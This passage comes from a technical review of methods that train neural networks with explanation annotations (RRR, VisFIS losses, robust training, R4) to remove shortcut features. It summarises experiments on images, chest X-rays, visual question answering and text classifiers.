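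A penalty on the maps changes this calculation because training now discourages weights that put attribution on the patches. Perhaps 99% of the models that ignore the patches then have clean maps, but so do 95% of those that still use them. A clean map now multiplies the odds that a model ignores the patches by only 1.04. The penalty may have made more models ignore the patches, but the map can no longer show whether it did, so the developer needs a measurement that training did not optimize.

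Dembinsky and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

### Three shortcuts and four losses

The images show an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, resized, rotated and placed at random on a photograph from CIFAR-10. The network has to classify the clothing. The shortcut is a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the training images, it matches the clothing with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. One test set keeps this probability, and another lowers it to 0.1, which is chance for ten classes, so the shortcut no longer helps.

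They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. The four losses come from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022):

- Sufficiency trains the network to classify a copy of the image that shows only the object.
- Uncertainty covers the object and trains the network to give every class the same probability.
- Invariance penalizes attribution outside the object, $\lVert \xi \odot (1-E)\rVert_1$.
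- Alignment penalizes any mismatch between the attribution map and the object, $1 - \cos(\xi, E)$.

Here $E$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the reverse of an RRR mask, and $\xi$ is the absolute value of the input gradient, scaled to sum to 1 over the whole map. Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training images, while Invariance and Alignment act on the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues also trained networks with all four losses together.

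Invariance is the closest of the four to RRR, but the scaling means a network can also satisfy it by raising its gradients on the object. Suppose the gradients add up to 2 on the object and 2 on the patch, so half the map lies outside the object. If the object's total rises to 18, only a tenth of the map lies outside, although the network's sensitivity to the patch is still 2. RRR penalizes the unscaled gradient, so this change would not lower its penalty. The results are therefore better evidence about attribution losses in general than about RRR.

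### Accuracy and reliance on edited images

Without any of these losses, ResNet18 clearly used the shortcuts. As the shortcut matched the clothing more often in training, accuracy rose on the test set that kept the shortcut and fell on the one that randomized it.

Sufficiency helped most against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, which disappear when the network sees only the object. It helped less, and less consistently, against colour casts, which stay on the object. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive on colour casts, but their gains never matched Sufficiency's best. None of the losses helped noticeably when the training data had no shortcut. The ViT results followed the same pattern, with less room for improvement.

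Dembinsky and colleagues chose the weight of each loss based on accuracy on the test set with random shortcuts, so all the reported gains are somewhat optimistic, including the 1.6 points for attribution losses.

They then measured reliance directly, using images that contained only the object or only the shortcut. Their score is the difference between the two accuracies,

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}.$$

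For example, a network that correctly classifies 80% of the object-only images and 30% of the shortcut-only images scores 50 points. With patches of all three strengths, networks given ordinary training did better on the shortcut alone than on the object alone. Sufficiency shifted reliance toward the object most consistently, again for patches and strong backgrounds. The shifts from Invariance and Alignment were smaller and less regular. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but it often lowered accuracy on the object alone as well.

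The object-only test favours Sufficiency, which trains models on the same kind of image, so some of its higher score may come from training on plain backgrounds. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts does not have this problem, and it also improved for patches and strong backgrounds.

### How the explanations changed

Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility as the share of attribution that fell on the object, using six explanation methods. Invariance and Alignment raised this share most. The improvement was clearest for the input gradient, which they had used in training, and for two methods that average gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which hide parts of the image and record how the output changes. These three come closer to measuring what the network relies on, so we would expect this pattern if training had changed the gradients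 more than the network's behaviour.

They also tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with the average colour, 5% at a time, and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the original prediction survives step $i$ when the pixels with the highest attribution go first, and 0 otherwise. Let $L_i$ be the same when the pixels with the lowest attribution go first. The score adds up the differences over all $n$ steps and gives each step a weight $w_i$:

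$$\sum_i w_i\,(L_i-M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3.$$

A faithful map should score high, because removing its top-ranked pixels should change the prediction early. With 20 steps, the cubic factor gives step 1 a weight of 1 and step 10 a weight of 0.17, so the early steps count most.

When the patch matched the clothing 95% of the time, the combined loss did well on most measures. Accuracy with random shortcuts rose, and both the network's reliance and its heat maps shifted toward the object, but the faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations had shifted further toward the object than the network's behaviour had. The unpenalized network's maps could score well because they correctly highlighted the patch.

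Faithfulness can also fall without an attribution loss. With strongly correlated backgrounds, Sufficiency, which never trains on an explanation, improved both accuracy and reliance, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. A faithfulness score measures only whether the map describes the evidence a network uses, not whether that evidence is right.

### Training on the wrong regions

Better accuracy after explanation training does not prove that the annotations caused the improvement. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture. In the dataset they used, VQA-CPv2, the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a network that answers from the question alone does badly on the test.

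One study tested HINT and SCR (self-critical reasoning), a related method that also rewards sensitivity to relevant regions. As a control, it trained the same networks to be sensitive to regions that people considered irrelevant, or to random ones. Without either method, the network's test accuracy was 40.1%.

| Regions used as targets | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
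| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The gain of eight or nine points did not depend on the annotations. Networks trained on relevant regions were more likely to be most sensitive to a relevant region when they answered correctly, so the annotations did affect the explanations. But this was true of only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR.

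Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to a general regularizing effect that kept the network from learning the usual answers too well. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. To test this, they added a loss that pushed the scores of all answers toward zero on 1% of the training data. The resulting model reached 48.9% accuracy without any annotations. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in the training and test data, HINT and SCR both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

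The shortcut in VQA-CPv2 is in the question, where image annotations can't mark it, so the dataset is a poor test of whether marking a coloured patch reduces a model's reliance on that patch. But the control applies to any explanation loss. Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP also worked with misplaced masks, which shows that the problem is not limited to question answering.

Ying and colleagues repeated the random-annotation control with their four losses and found that the annotations did matter. The table shows results on CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes with exact object masks. The shifted test set changes how often each type of question appears. Stability is the share of predictions that stay the same when irrelevant objects are added to an image that shows only the relevant ones. Agreement is the rank correlation between the explanation and the annotation,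 multiplied by 100.

| Training | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, shifted test | Stability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 36.8% | 77.9% | 28.8 |
| Invariance | 71.4% | 38.9% | 76.3% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 79.5% | 37.2 |
| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 90.8% | 16.3 |
| All four losses | 72.8% | 43.8% | 91.7% | 22.7 |
| All four, random annotations | 69.7% | 33.3% | – | – |

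The combined loss did worse than ordinary training when the annotations were random, so regularization alone cannot explain its gain with real annotations. But the most accurate network had less plausible explanations than the network trained the ordinary way. Training for invariance, which pushes the attribution of irrelevant objects toward zero, also did not make predictions more stable when those objects appeared.

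Alignment was the best single loss on the shifted test, unlike in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments. The networks here received a list of detected objects instead of pixels, and the test changed the questions instead of a visual shortcut. Either difference could explain the different results.

### When plausible explanations predict accuracy

Ying and colleagues also examined four million individual predictions. They sorted the explanations by faithfulness, checking whether the network kept its prediction when it was given only the highlighted objects and lost confidence when those objects were removed. When explanations were faithful, predictions with the most plausible ones were correct about 90% of the time, and predictions with the least plausible ones about 12.5%. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

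This is an association, so it does not show that making an explanation more plausible would correct the answer. It does explain why the average plausibility of a model's explanations is a poor guide to the model's accuracy. Across models, the correlation between the two was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

### Chest X-rays with a reversed shortcut

The same separation between explanations and accuracy appears in medical images. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, built two chest X-ray datasets with natural shortcuts. The first, for detecting an enlarged heart, combines images from two hospital collections. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one collection, and in the test data 90% came from the other. The second, for detecting pneumonia, is built the same way, but the shortcut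 is the direction from which the X-ray was taken.

They compared RRR with two other penalties. GradMask penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores outside the mask. ActDiff penalizes differences between the network's internal activations for an image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. They also trained networks directly on the shuffled copies, to see what the masks could achieve without any penalty. Overlap is the intersection over union between the mask and the pixels with the largest input gradients. These are averages over ten runs:

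| Training | AUC, hospital shortcut | Overlap | AUC, direction shortcut | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

An AUC of 0.20 is far below chance because the shortcut now indicates the wrong class. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68 without improving the overlap, while GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than chance. On the hospital data, both penalties improved accuracy and overlap, yet training on shuffled copies gave a higher AUC with no gain in overlap.

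RRR barely changed the explanations, so its poor results do not show that it corrected them while the model kept relying on the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues tried penalty weights only up to 10, so the penalty may have been too weak, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Their other control was a version of each dataset without the shortcut. On these versions, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia. ActDiff reached only 0.63 and 0.60, while GradMask and RRR stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training. A method that removes a shortcut effectively can therefore reduce performance when there is no shortcut.

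Viviano and colleagues point out that a convolutional network can learn a feature inside the mask and still respond to something similar outside it, so attribution outside the mask doesn't prove that the network relies on a shortcut. The network could also rely on a shortcut when attribution falls inside the mask, because that region may contain traces of which hospital the image came from.

### Hiding evidence in the lower layers of a text classifier

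In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked text classifiers with attributions they had not used in training. They trained BigBird on SST sentences with annotated words, as Joshi and colleagues had done, and tested it on other reviews.

One of their losses pushed the attention weights in the last layer toward the annotated words. Another used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers. They first added each loss to the classification loss in the usual way. Then they required it to be nearly as low as training could make it:

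$$\min_\theta L_{\text{class}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b.$$

DecompX, an attribution method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network, served as an independent check. The attribution columns show the AUC for ranking annotated words above the others, where 50 is chance. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, long film reviews |
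|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Attention loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Attention loss, forced low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout loss | 37.0 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Rollout loss, forced low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

The attention loss made last-layer attention agree much better with the annotators, but the DecompX attributions hardly changed. A transformer mixes information between words at every layer, so by the last layer, the representation of an annotated word such as "enchanting" may also contain information from the rest of the sentence. The network can therefore attend to the annotated word in that layer and still use the other words.

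Rollout is harder to satisfy this way because it covers every layer. Training with the usual combined loss barely changed it. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the loss down, all the attributions moved toward the annotated words, but F1 fell on every dataset, so the annotated words alone were apparently not enough for the best predictions.

The usual attention loss improved F1 on long film reviews by two points, mainly because fewer runs did very badly. Independent attributions from DecompX barely changed, so greater reliance on the annotated words is unlikely to explain the gain. Deleting words would test their effect more directly than DecompX, which is still an attribution method.

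Image classifiers have sometimes done better on this kind of check. Chen and colleagues measured how often explanations pointed to the marked object, using RISE, an explanation method that hides random parts of an image and was not used in training. For ResNet-101, the rate rose from 40.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 44.3% with RRR and 46.0% with their own method. For ViT, RRR lowered the rate from 38.0% to 37.0%. A penalty can therefore change more than the attribution it targets, but this depends on the network.

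### Tests of reliance

These experiments suggest four tests that a developer can run after training. The most direct is to swap the marked region between examples of different classes and leave everything else alone. If $x'_n$ is example $n$ after the swap, the average change in the output is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lvert f(x_n)-f(x'_n)\rvert.$$

Swapping a feature changes it by a realistic amount, so it can reveal that the model relies on the feature even when the gradient at the original example is near zero. Swapping an unmarked region of the same size shows how much of the change in the model's output comes from the editing itself.

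| Test | Sign that the model uses the shortcut | What can make the result misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Swap or randomize the marked region | The output changes | Copies of the shortcut remain outside the mask, or the edit leaves visible traces |
| Show only the shortcut, then only the relevant evidence | Accuracy on the shortcut alone is above chance | The images look unlike normal ones, or the model trained on similar edits |
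| Use test data where the shortcut is random or reversed | Accuracy falls | The new data differ in other ways too |
| Compute attributions not used in training | The shortcut gets a high attribution | The new method is too similar to the one in the loss |

A low $R$ does not show that a model relies on the relevant evidence, because a model that gives the same answer to every input has an $R$ of zero. Ying and colleagues' Uncertainty loss had a similar problem. It raised stability from 77.9% to 86.6%, but accuracy on images showing only the relevant objects fell from 48.8% to 10.8%. Developers therefore also need to measure accuracy on the relevant evidence.

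Tests on edited images also cannot replace data from the setting where the model will be used. Ying and colleagues tried to predict accuracy on the shifted test set from measurements on ordinary data. Ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with shifted accuracy, and adding their three tests on edited images gave 0.852. The tests may have missed the shift because they edited the images, while the shift was in the questions.

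To find out why a penalty helped, a developer can train two more models. The first keeps the penalty but uses random masks, and if it improves as much, the annotations were unnecessary. The second drops the penalty and uses the correct masks only to edit the training images. The penalty was unnecessary if this model does just as well.

Developers should also keep at least one test that they don't use to choose the penalty weight. A developer who tries many weights and keeps the one with the lowest $R$ has optimized for $R$ too, so they need new examples or a different test to check the result.

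## What can be done when flat gradients at the training points are not enough?

A developer can vary the region marked as irrelevant in each example and train the model to give the right answer every time, or penalize the gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each example, not just at the example itself. Both methods have usually outperformed RRR in their inventors' experiments. Both still need masks, and the versions with a guarantee have worked only in small networks.

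### Training on changes to the marked region

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo and colleagues add a second term to the usual loss, the highest loss that a limited change to the marked features can cause:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \mu \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n+\xi\odot A_n),\,y_n\big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the change, and no feature can change by more than $\kappa$. Multiplying by the mask $A_n$ keeps the unmarked features fixed, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the new term.

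The new term's effect depends heavily on the limit $\kappa$. In the cubic example from earlier, where the classifier's score was $4g(s)$, the loss at $s=1$ is 0.018. If we keep $s$ between −1 and 1, the highest loss within a distance $\kappa$ of that point is 0.019 for $\kappa=0.1$, 0.69 for $\kappa=1$ and 4.02 for $\kappa=2$. With a small $\kappa$, the new term therefore misses this shortcut almost as completely as the gradient penalty does.

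Nobody can find the worst change exactly in a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest adds random noise to the marked features several times and averages the losses.

The second searches for the worst change with projected gradient descent, a standard method for finding adversarial examples. Each of its seven steps moves the marked features in the direction that raises the loss, then limits each feature's total change to at most $\kappa$. The search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so it may underestimate the true maximum.

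The third, interval propagation, computes a range of possible values for every unit in the network. Consider the ReLU network that was flat around both training values:

$$h(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2s-1) - 1.$$

If $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the first ReLU lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between $1-1-1=-1$ and $3-0-1=2$. The true range is 0 to 1. The computed range is wider because it combines the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of the other, although no single $s$ produces both.

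Training uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct class still has the highest score, no allowed change can alter the prediction, a guarantee that random noise and gradient search cannot give. But the ranges grow wider with every layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

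### Why this needs less smoothing

Their analysis of the gradient penalty (Theorem 1) showed that it controls a shortcut only if the whole function is very smooth. Theorem 2 treats robust training in the same setting, with a relevant feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. Let $\mathcal X$ be the set of possible inputs and $\hat{\mathcal X}$ the part of it where the trained model has a low loss. The theorem measures the gaps in this coverage by

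$$C = \max_{x\in\mathcal X}\;\min_{\hat x\in\hat{\mathcal X}} |x_2-\hat x_2|,$$

and states that

$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}.$$

As in Theorem 1, a small $\alpha/\beta$ means smooth functions. Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest output, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the greatest distance along the shortcut from any input to its nearest training example.

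The proof first shows that the slope along the shortcut is at most $(\alpha/\beta)\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$. Every input is within $C$ of one that the model handles well, so the model's output for it can be off by at most $C$ times this slope. The factor of 2 appears because the outputs for two inputs can both be off. If $\alpha/\beta$, $\delta_{\max}$ and $f_{\max}$ are all 1, lowering $C$ from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the limit from 1 to 0.1 without making the function smoother.

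However, the theorem takes $C$ as given and does not show that training will make it small. A small $C$ is much harder to achieve when the mask covers hundreds of pixels than when the shortcut is a single number.

### Many copies of the shortcut

Heo and colleagues show the difficulty with a linear model that predicts a number $y$. It has $D$ irrelevant features, each exactly equal to $y$ in the training data, and one relevant feature that equals $y$ plus noise with variance $1/K$. Their Proposition 1 states that training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features gives the weights

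$$w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}.$$

With one irrelevant feature and $K=10$, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.91. With 90 irrelevant features, it gets 0.1, and the irrelevant features get 0.01 each, or 0.9 together. Averaging these 90 noisy copies leaves an error with variance 1/90, compared with 1/10 for the relevant feature, so their average still predicts $y$ better. If all the copies shifted by 1 when people used the model, its output would shift by 0.9.

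A worst-case search would penalize these weights more than random noise does. Independent noise mostly cancels over 90 features and typically moves the output by about 0.09, while raising all the copies by 1 moves it by 0.9. In a nonlinear network, however, the search may not find such a coordinated change, so Heo and colleagues combine robust training with RRR by adding RRR's penalty to the loss.

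Proposition 1 does not by itself explain why the combination should help. For a linear model with squared error, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the marked features changes the expected loss to

$$(y-w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_{d\ \text{marked}} w_d^2.$$

The extra term is a squared gradient penalty with coefficient $\sigma^2$, so RRR with that coefficient would learn the same weights and have the same weakness. Only experiments can justify combining the methods.

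### How well robust training works

The table gives average and worst-group accuracy over three runs, and running times on ISIC relative to ordinary training. Decoy MNIST here is the harder version described earlier, in which the decoy fills half the image. The plant images show healthy leaves and leaves with leaf spot disease, and the shortcut is the nutrient solution behind the leaf. Heo and colleagues tested on plant images with the background replaced by a constant colour.

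| Training | Time | Decoy MNIST, average / worst | Plant, average / worst | ISIC, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 15.1% / 10.5% | 71.3% / 54.8% | 77.3% / 55.9% |
| RRR | 2.3 | 72.5% / 46.2% | 72.4% / 68.2% | 76.4% / 60.2% |
| Random noise | – | 29.5% / 19.5% | 76.3% / 64.5% | 77.1% / 55.2% |
| Gradient search | 4.9 | 67.6% / 51.4% | 79.8% / 78.5% | 78.7% / 64.4% |
| Intervals | 2.2 | 68.1% / 47.6% | 76.6% / 73.8% | 75.1% / 64.2% |
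| Gradient search + RRR | 7.0 | 96.9% / 95.8% | 79.4% / 76.7% | 79.6% / 67.5% |
| Intervals + RRR | 3.5 | 96.9% / 95.0% | 81.7% / 80.1% | 78.4% / 65.2% |

The combination made by far the largest difference on Decoy MNIST. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured gradients on the training images. With RRR, the gradient on the decoy had a median size of 0.0023, but this was about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had flattened the response to both. With intervals, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, but only a twentieth of the gradient on the digit. The combined loss kept both the decoy gradient and its ratio to the digit gradient low.

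Adding a penalty to gradient search did not always help. Adding RRR slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on the plant images. On ISIC, it raised worst-group accuracy by three points, less than the standard deviation of 4.3 points for gradient search alone. Adding a penalty on attention maps changed little for a small transformer on Decoy MNIST.

The gains on ISIC also had a cost that worst-group accuracy hides:

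| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| RRR | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| Gradient search + RRR | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

RRR improved results on the worst group, benign lesions without a patch, but missed many more cancers. A network that classified more lesions as benign would show the same pattern. The average of the benign unpatched and malignant groups fell from 67.8% to 65.2% with RRR and rose to 70.0% with the combination, so the combination did somewhat more than shift the threshold for classifying a lesion as benign.

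Heo and colleagues also measured reliance on the patches directly, by painting over them in the benign images with an average colour. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% with gradient search, from 98.5% to 81.6% with intervals, and from 99.6% to 82.5% with intervals and RRR. The standard deviations on the edited images were between 9.5 and 17 points, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain, but all three networks still used the patches. They don't report these figures for ordinary training or RRR alone.

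### Penalizing the gradient in a neighbourhood

Ghitu and colleagues went back to penalizing the gradient, but changed where the penalty applies. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), uses the largest gradient that the marked features can have anywhere within a distance $r$ of the example:

$$\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<r}\big\lVert A_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n+A_n\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2.$$

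In the cubic example, the gradient is zero at $s=1$ but 1.125 at $s=0.5$, so a radius slightly over 0.5 produces a substantial penalty. The ReLU network $h$ is flat from 0.5 upwards, so R4 would not penalize its reliance on the shortcut at any radius below 0.5.

If the largest marked gradient in the neighbourhood is $\delta^\star$, changing the marked features within the neighbourhood can move the output by at most $\delta^\star r$, because the change in output is the integral of the gradient along the way. RRR has no such limit. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser limit, $\delta^\star r(1+r/2)$, but their proof wrongly assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivative. For example, the ripple $0.01\sin(300x)$ has a slope of at most 3 but a second derivative as large as 900. Their result still holds because the simpler limit does not need this assumption.

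They also argue that R4 should handle shortcuts spread over many features better than robust training. For a linear model with $k$ marked features, they show that if no allowed change moves the output by more than $\tau$, the marked weights have a combined size of at most $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/r$, a limit that weakens as $k$ grows. But the largest change allowed in a linear model's output is exactly $r$ times the combined size of the marked weights, so that size is at most $\tau/r$ for any $k$. As with Proposition 1, the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

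R4 comes in three forms that parallel the approximations in robust training:

- The sampled form draws random changes to the marked region and keeps the worst. As Ghitu and colleagues note, each sample costs one forward and one backward pass.
- The adversarial form searches for the worst change by gradient steps.
- The certified form propagates intervals through the forward pass and then through the backward pass, which gives a range for every entry of the input gradient. This costs at most four times as much as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

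The sampled and adversarial forms can miss the largest gradient, and the certified form overestimates it. The formulas that Ghitu and colleagues give for all three also differ from the objective above, because they measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the example rather than how large it is. Taken literally, they would not penalize the linear model $3s$, since its gradient is 3 everywhere. The experiments may also have penalized the gradient's size, but this is unclear from the formulas.

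### Results for R4

Ghitu and colleagues compared R4 with ordinary training, RRR, and intervals combined with RRR. They used the original Decoy MNIST, which has a small square in a corner, so their figures are not comparable with those of Heo and colleagues. Decoy DERM adds similar coloured squares to skin images.

| Dataset | Ordinary, average / worst | RRR, average / worst | Intervals + RRR, average / worst | Best R4 form, average / worst |
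|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9% / 22.4% | 92.2% / 85.4% | 93.1% / 88.1% | 97.0% / 94.7% (certified) |
| Decoy DERM | 50.3% / 48.4% | 68.4% / 68.3% | 70.2% / 70.1% | 78.2% / 78.1% (certified) |
| Decoy IMDB | 50.0% / 0.1% | 71.4% / 64.7% | – | 86.8% / 83.0% (adversarial) |
| ISIC | 82.0% / 51.7% | 72.5% / 63.0% | 83.3% / 70.9% | 87.3% / 78.2% (sampled) |
| Plant | 70.8% / 52.5% | 74.5% / 64.8% | 76.5% / 76.0% | 82.7% / 82.3% (certified) |

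On ISIC, RRR raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10. Ghitu and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming insensitive to the whole image, including the unmarked regions. R4 raised both accuracies. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image, instead of taking the largest as R4 does, also avoided the drop in average accuracy (86.2%), but left worst-group accuracy at 64.6%. Gradient penalties therefore don't have to lower average accuracy, and searching for the largest gradient seems to do more than smooth out noise.

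In the film-review dataset Decoy IMDB, every positive training review starts with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review has one of the two words at random. For text, R4 replaces listed misleading words with others from the list and penalizes the gradient with respect to their embeddings. The ordinary BERT model scores 50.0% and 0.1%, which is what a classifier that used only the planted word would score if each group is a combination of word and label. Deleting the listed words would be a natural comparison, since the developer already has the list, but Ghitu and colleagues do not report it.

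For Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions, both groups of researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on six classes. They measured relative core sensitivity,

$$100\cdot\frac{a_1-a_2}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},$$

where $a_1$ is the accuracy with noise on the irrelevant region, $a_2$ the accuracy with noise on the rest, and $\bar a$ their average. If noise on the irrelevant region leaves 90% of predictions correct and noise elsewhere leaves 50%, the score is 67. Ghitu and colleagues report 48.5 for ordinary training, 51.6 for RRR and 68.5 for adversarial R4. RRR lowered average accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, but R4 left it unchanged. In the experiments of Heo and colleagues, gradient search with RRR raised the score from 47.9 to 65.0 and lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 94.6%.

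### How far to trust these gains

No single form of R4 was best on every dataset, and a developer would have to choose one without seeing the test results. The sampled form did best on ISIC, but its worst-group accuracy on the plant images was only 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. The adversarial form's worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 66.7%, below the 70.9% for intervals combined with RRR. Other standard deviations were also large, including 12 points for adversarial R4 and 20 for RRR on Decoy IMDB. On the plant images, Heo and colleagues had reported 80.1% for intervals combined with RRR, so R4's lead over that method may be closer to two points than six.

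The certified form was the most accurate on Decoy MNIST, but that network had only one hidden layer of 512 units. When Ghitu and colleagues added layers, the certified form's accuracy fell rapidly, although the gradients on the marked region stayed almost constant. Training had preserved the guarantee at the expense of classification. They did not run this form on ResNet-18 or BERT. In some of the deeper networks, the sampled and adversarial forms beat RRR and robust training by up to 40 points in the worst group.

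Weight decay may also explain some of the gains that researchers attribute to the explanation losses. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of RRR and the robust methods depended strongly on weight decay and hardly at all on how many images had masks, which is consistent with Theorem 1. The certified form is an exception, because it was trained on this dataset without weight decay and failed only when it had no masks.

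In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found that a larger learning rate made gradients less sensitive to small changes in the input, with almost no increase in training time. Penalizing curvature explicitly also reduced this sensitivity, but made training about four times slower. They prove a version of the learning-rate effect under idealized assumptions about training near convergence. Lower curvature could make RRR more reliable, but they aimed to stabilize attributions, not to remove shortcuts.

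There is little independent evidence for robust training or R4. Vihari Piratla and Matthew Wicker worked on both, so the results come from overlapping teams. A 2026 study by Dembinsky and colleagues tested neither method. Their Sufficiency loss uses the same idea as robust training, and it did better than their attribution penalties. That result supports training on changed inputs, but it isn't evidence for or against penalizing the largest gradient nearby.

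Both methods also change only what the mask covers, so even a larger radius does not help against an unmarked copy of the shortcut.

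## How much annotation is needed, and how can it be reduced?

A few dozen masks have been enough to remove a shortcut when people already knew what it was and could mark it exactly. Often they don't know, and finding a shortcut can take more work than marking it. The developer has to discover the shortcut, then mark it accurately enough in enough examples.

### Finding an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well inspecting heat maps reveals shortcuts. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after planting a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the planted signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as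 faulty if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class that had carried the signal in training, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared input-gradient maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On their similarity score, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate.

| Model | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
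| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as strongly when the model ignores it as when the model uses it, and on the dog photographs they highlight an ignored tag even more strongly. A developer who sees a bright tag on a heat map could easily spend time annotating a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

Heat maps can also miss a real shortcut. If only a few images have the tag, the developer may inspect images without it, where no map can highlight it. On untagged hand X-rays, the gradient maps of faulty and normal models did differ, with a similarity of 0.37. But a developer has no normal model for comparison, and the difference would not show that a tag was the cause. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

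Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings of the faulty model:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 3 | 3 |
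| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (sensitivity to named concepts) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but the only group to reject the model was the one that had received a warning and seen TCAV explanations. TCAV requires someone to name the concept in advance, so it can help confirm a suspicion but is little help in forming one. A rating of 3 is weak evidence that people had noticed the fault, because those who had received a warning gave the normal model a 3 in three of the four conditions.

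Fixing one shortcut may expose another, as happened with the dark corners of the skin photographs. Friedrich and colleagues then left that dataset out of their remaining tests because it might contain more shortcuts.

### Testing a suspected attribute

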